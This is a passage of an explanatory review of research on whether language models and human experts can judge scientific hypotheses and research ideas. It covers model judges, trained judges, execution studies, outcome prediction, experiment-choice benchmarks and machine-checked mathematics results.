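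Social scientists gave the models' hypotheses the lowest ratings on all three criteria, by small margins. The researchers suggest that several theories often compete to explain the same social phenomenon, so a hypothesis that makes sense under one may not convince someone who works with another. They also point out that fields may use the scale differently.

### How closely model judges matched the authors

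The researchers gave the scientists' rating instructions to three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The web-searching model agreed with the scientists most, and agreement was highest on probability. Showing a model the scientist's own hypotheses, so that it could take the scientist's point of view, improved agreement in most cases, but not significantly for the web-searching model.

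A correlation of 0.35 is low, but each hypothesis had only one human rater, so we don't know how well a second expert would have agreed with the first. In a study of peer review covering 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61.0 percent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. A judge near the 0.35 limit would therefore match a scientist about as well as one conference reviewer matches another. The comparison is loose because reviewers judge whole papers.

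The model judges' scores also bunched tightly in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists used the extremes and rated weak hypotheses harshly. Telling the judges to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9 increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

Compression matters most when a judge has to choose between two hypotheses, because compressed scores are often tied. On 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had preferred one hypothesis, the judges scored each hypothesis separately, and their scores favored the scientist's choice only 30 to 55 percent of the time. A tie appears to have counted as an error, so a result below 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean that a judge did worse than guessing. If Gemini tied on 45 percent of the pairs and agreed with the scientist on 55 percent of the rest, its accuracy would be about 30 percent, the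 lowest figure in the test. With half a point for each tie, it would be about 53 percent.

Direct comparison, which allowed no ties, raised accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.61. But the verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. The researchers don't report whether averaging over both orders would have helped.

Older automatic measures of novelty, including shared word sequences and embedding distance from the puzzle, also performed near chance. Another measure was how improbable the text of a hypothesis was according to a language model. Scores from four models correlated closely with one another (0.84 to 0.94), but their average had almost no relation to the scientists' novelty ratings.

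### Did the judges overrate the models' novelty?

For 5,000 puzzles, two of the judges also scored the authors' own hypotheses. These scored 2 to 4 percent higher than the models' hypotheses on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not significant. The models' hypotheses scored much higher on novelty.

| Average novelty (1 to 9) | Authors' hypotheses | Models' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
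| DeepSeek R1 | 6.20 | 7.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 6.67 |

Writing style is an unlikely explanation, because o3-mini had put the authors' hypotheses into words. But the survey can't show that the judges were wrong, because no scientist scored the authors' hypotheses. Si and colleagues' reviewers, who rated both human and model ideas blind, also found the model's ideas more novel.

The set-up also favoured the models. The models were told to propose new and untested ideas, while the authors needed hypotheses they could test with the money and equipment they had. The judges measured novelty against a background taken from the authors' introduction. A good introduction leads up to the authors' hypothesis, so the hypothesis will look like the expected next step even if it surprised the field. Still, Gemini's gap of 2.3 points is large enough to suggest a real preference for model-written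 ideas.

### A model trained on the scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues also trained a judge of their own from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Training worked as follows:

1. The researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, such as hypothesis A over hypothesis B for novelty. They left out ties and pairs whose order they expected to follow from the others, because including those made the model memorise its training data.
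2. The model read one hypothesis at a time, with the background, the puzzle and the scientist's own hypotheses, and gave it a number for each criterion.
3. A formula compared the two numbers with the scientist's choice and calculated a penalty, called the loss.
4. The training program adjusted the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeated this over many pairs.

If the preferred hypothesis scores Δ points more than the other one, the loss is

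−log [1 / (1 + e^−(Δ − λm))]

where *m* is the gap between the scientist's two ratings and *λ* sets how much that gap counts. Suppose the model puts the preferred hypothesis one point ahead. With *λ* = 0, the loss is 0.31. With *λ* = 0.5 and ratings two points apart, it rises to 0.69, so the model has to separate the two hypotheses further when the scientist had a strong preference.

The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist preferred. Ranges for the general model cover the four fields.

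| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Trained model, all fields | 0.62–0.63 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Trained model, biology only | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

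The researchers report that trained models outperformed the best existing judges by up to 27 percent, but that comparison is with judges that score each hypothesis separately. The general model beat the web-searching judge by only one or two points on novelty when that judge compared hypotheses directly. Specialised models did better in fields with plenty of ratings, such as biology. They could fail with fewer ratings, and the chemistry model's accuracy on feasibility was 0.48.

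The trained models exceeded the agreement between human reviewers on most of these results, but the general model scored below the reviewers' 0.61 on feasibility in biology (0.57) and chemistry (0.59). The reviewers were also judging different material, so a trained model's score of 0.67 does not show that it rates these hypotheses better than human experts.

The trained model may have succeeded partly because its input included the scientist's own hypotheses, which the prompt for direct comparison left out. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable, more feasible and less novel, so a model could predict many of their choices just by measuring similarity. That would be useful for predicting what one scientist will like, but it would not help a funder choose between proposals from strangers. Retraining the model without the scientist's hypotheses would show how much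 its accuracy depends on them.

### Would newer judges do better?

All three prompted judges are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's higher agreement with experts suggests that a current model might do better. But GPT-6 Astra rated worked-out proposals, which give a judge more information than a hypothesis of one to three sentences. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on 43 of 60 choices about which of two proposals was more original (72 percent, with an interval of about 59 to 81 percent). There were only two annotators, and each choice was between a model's proposal and a human reference, so much of the agreement could come from GPT-5.1 and the annotators both tending to favor the same source.

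How researchers obtain a score from a model may also matter. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that ranking hypotheses by a model's internal probabilities separates correct ones from plausible but incorrect ones better than asking the model for a verdict. Bao and colleagues tested a similar measure for detecting novelty rather than correctness, which may be why it failed.

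Newer systems can still be too lenient. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a test by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton, in which a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to research the questions behind two conference submissions. The submissions' authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system had settled on a hypothesis too early and reviewed its own work too generously to catch the problem.

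## Which ideas work when they are tried, and who can tell in advance?

A model's agreement with experts can't show which of them judges ideas better. If experts pick the better of two ideas 55 percent of the time, a model picks it 65 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will choose the same idea in only 51.5 percent of pairs (0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45). The model would seem to be guessing even though it is the better judge, and a model that copied the experts would score 100 percent. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, has this weakness because it scores models by their agreement with researchers.

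The alternative is to carry out the ideas and compare the results with what people and models expected.

### What happened when 43 researchers tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research proposals from their earlier blind study, in which reviewers had judged an AI agent's ideas more novel than specialists' ideas. They had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each, 19 written by specialists and 24 by the agent, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers named the topics they preferred and were randomly assigned a proposal from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. They had three months, spent about 100 hours on average, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers, with four or five reviews per paper.

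| Average score (1 to 10) | Specialists, before | Specialists, after | Model, before | Model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the specialists' on all four measures before anyone tried them and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The study shows that the model's lead disappeared, but it is only weak evidence that the specialists' ideas turned out better. None of the differences between the final scores is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Three of the four are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

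Part of the fall was probably due to chance in which ideas people tried. The model's ideas in this sample started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 in the full earlier study, while the specialists' ideas started slightly below their average in that study. The model's initial lead was therefore 1.17 points here but only about 0.4 in the full study. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to drop at the next measurement. If both groups had started at their full-study averages, the model's ideas would have lost about one point relative to the specialists' instead of 1.83. For novelty, the initial lead was about the same in both samples, so this kind of luck doesn't explain why it vanished.

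The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups, such as replacing a dataset or adding a newer model. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others called for native speakers or experts to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. No specialist's idea needed this change. For one of the six, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human ratings. When Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly further than those of the specialists' ideas.

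Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original plan (6.48 and 6.42) and for code quality (3.58 for both). However, people spent an average of 94 hours on each of the model's ideas, compared with 113 on each of the others.

### How well the first reviewers foresaw the results

Human experts gave all the first scores, and their predictions were wrong too. They expected the model's ideas to beat the specialists' by more than a point on effectiveness, but the model's ideas ended up 0.66 points less effective.

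The experts' scores did not predict much within each group either. Si and colleagues calculated how strongly the scores before and after execution correlated.

| Correlation between first and final scores | Model's ideas | Specialists' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These figures are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, the 95 percent interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the experts may have had some useful foresight. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers the correlations. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5 on both occasions, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5. But the table gives no evidence that a funder could have relied on the first scores to choose projects.

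The reviewers' comments help to explain why. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote of a model's idea for reducing bias, "This is pretty hard to predict." After execution, almost all reviewers discussed the results. One gave a low score to the model's "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it barely improved on simply prompting for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

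The study covers only ideas about prompting and only a 2024 model, so it can't tell us how a current model's ideas would fare.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Reviewers usually rate ideas for several qualities at once, so they may do better when they only have to predict a result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tests this with pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. The better idea is the one that won on more of the tests reported in the published paper. Twenty-five experts, five per topic, made predictions for 45 pairs on language processing, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Models also made predictions on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

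| Judge | 45 pairs | 1,585 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority of five | 48.9% | – |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 without special training | – | about 52% |
| GPT-4.1 with training and paper search | 64.4% | 77% |

The experts as a group did no better than guessing. The figure for the best experts is too high because the researchers used the same 45 pairs to identify them and to score them.

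The trained system got 29 pairs right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. The system is probably better than the experts, but this is not established because a gap of seven pairs could be due to chance. The system got 77 percent right on the full set, far above guessing, but no experts tried those pairs.

Untrained models may have done better than the table suggests. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and the researchers marked it wrong if it didn't choose the same idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on a tenth of the pairs, it was right on about 58 percent of the others. The rule is also stricter on the trained system than on the experts, who judged each pair only once.

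Training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes raised its accuracy from about 52 to 77 percent. Training it on its own written reasoning did not improve its accuracy, probably because reasoning that led to the right answer was often unsound. Training the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, perhaps because it had less information about recent research.

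A system like this could learn a shortcut, such as always preferring the more complicated idea. The researchers had a model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3 percent on pairs where a shortcut would have given the right answer and 68.5 percent on pairs where it would have given the wrong one. The system probably uses some of these shortcuts, but it does not depend on any one of them.

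Small models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards that rank methods by their results. It correctly predicted the better-performing idea in 77.1 percent of 869 test pairs, while GPT-5 did so in 61.1 percent. A version that also explained its predictions was right about 71 percent of the time.

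Leaderboard scores tend to improve over time, so recognising the more modern of two methods helps predict which scores higher. Mule and colleagues report that their model did not rely on this and also worked on pairs from other fields with results from 2024 or later.

Published ideas are an easier test in one respect, because somebody has already considered them worth a paper. The researchers therefore also tested the trained GPT-4.1 on 35 unpublished ideas from the execution study, about half of them written by a model. It had to predict whether each idea beat an existing method. After the researchers removed ties, it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6 percent, with an interval from about 47 to 78 percent. This result is encouraging, but 33 ideas are too few to rule out guessing. Unless the two outcomes were equally common, either always predicting that the new idea would win or always predicting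 that it would lose would also score above 50 percent.

### Citations as a substitute for results

Some ideas would take years to test. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* describes models trained to write proposals for research projects that a government agency might fund for several years. To estimate the proposals' value, the researchers used SciJudge, a model that predicts which of two pieces of research will have more citations. SciJudge compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from a real grant and the papers that followed. Proposals from the best of the trained models won 33 percent of these comparisons, while those from GPT-4.1 without extra training won 4 percent.

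SciJudge agreed with human annotators on 76.7 percent of a sample of comparisons, almost as often as the two annotators agreed with each other (80.0 percent). But the annotators were also guessing, because nobody had yet carried out or cited the proposals. The agreement shows that SciJudge's predictions of impact are similar to people's, and the execution study is a reason to doubt such predictions.

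Its accuracy on real citations varies with the test. *Night Science* reports an average of 82.7 percent, while Xin and colleagues measured 60.6 percent on their own material.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how good an idea is, because they also depend on how well researchers carry out and explain the work and on how many other people study the subject. A useful result in a small field can have fewer citations than a mediocre one in a crowded field, and some citations are criticisms. Even if every forecast of citations were correct, a funder who used the forecasts to choose proposals would tend to support topics that are already popular, which could narrow the range of research.

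### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers can usually try a small version of an idea, look at the result and change course. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model or protecting a model against malicious prompts.

1. The model under test, the "Researcher", reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
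2. A second model, the "Coder", writes the program and runs it. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.
3. The Researcher reads the results and designs the next experiment.
4. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful chip for AI, or 120 hours have passed in total.

The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. To compare a model with it, Jaffe and Sherburn took the lower of the two final scores and calculated

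compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach that score / model's chip hours to reach it

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. The average multiplier is 1 for a model that is twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another. The multipliers for the newest models combine two comparisons, one between the model and Claude Opus 5.0 and one between Opus 5.0 and the experts.

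Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an efficiency multiplier of 2.3. The interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain amount. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

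Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill from rating an idea on paper. A judge rates a fixed text once, whereas a researcher can make many wrong guesses if they take little effort to test and the results expose them quickly. Suppose one experiment has a 60 percent chance of helping and takes half an hour, and another has a 70 percent chance and takes ten hours. A judge should rate the second idea higher, but a sensible researcher would usually start with the first.

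In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn showed models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and asked them to predict its score. Across 1,173 experiments, repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on a scale adjusted for how much scores usually change. Random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two. Models can therefore beat experts at finding good solutions while predicting single experiments rather imprecisely, though no experts took this test.

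Feedback seems to matter a good deal. On four of the tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method and the running scores, so models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with still had feedback. Models also handled noisy results less carefully than the strongest experts, who first measured how much a score varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

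Good results did not require inventions. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they borrowed. Most of the weaker attempts adjusted a known recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined several known methods. None contained a component missing from the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent adjusted a known recipe, 72 percent combined known methods, and 8 percent changed a known component. The tasks may not call for inventions, so this is weak evidence that models can't make them.

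*TastyBench*, another project on research judgement, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which goal to pursue) from tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it). Opus 5.5's result concerns only tactical taste, because the researchers set the goal for all eight tasks.

### When a proof checker decides

In mathematics, a computer can test some ideas conclusively. A program can check a proof written in the formal language Lean, whether a person or a model wrote it, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve, but they don't have to decide whether the argument is convincing.

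In 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. The computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by late September a newer internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize.

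On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People therefore did little to steer the model towards these solutions.

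Success on one problem in eleven is enough when checking takes little work, because nobody has to predict which attempts will succeed. Prediction matters much more for research ideas like those in the execution study, because carrying out 4,000 of them at 100 hours each would take 400,000 hours of expert work.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release includes Lean proofs, but these conclusively check only the results that have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. A complete formal proof would have exposed such an error before publication.

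Solved open problems are the strongest evidence so far that models can come up with ideas people haven't had. People may have already thought of a model's unusual product idea and rejected it, but this can't be true of a proof that mathematicians had looked for and failed to find. The evidence is stronger for famous problems such as Navier–Stokes, which many experts had attempted for decades, than for lesser-known problems, which may have stayed open because few people worked on them. A correct proof does not by itself show that the method is original, since a new result can come from a new combination of known techniques.

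The release doesn't show whether models can choose worthwhile questions, because mathematicians had already decided that the problems given to the model were worth solving. A proof checker such as Lean can't make that decision. It would accept a correct proof of the sum of two random 100-digit numbers, which probably nobody has proved before, but no mathematician would care about the answer.
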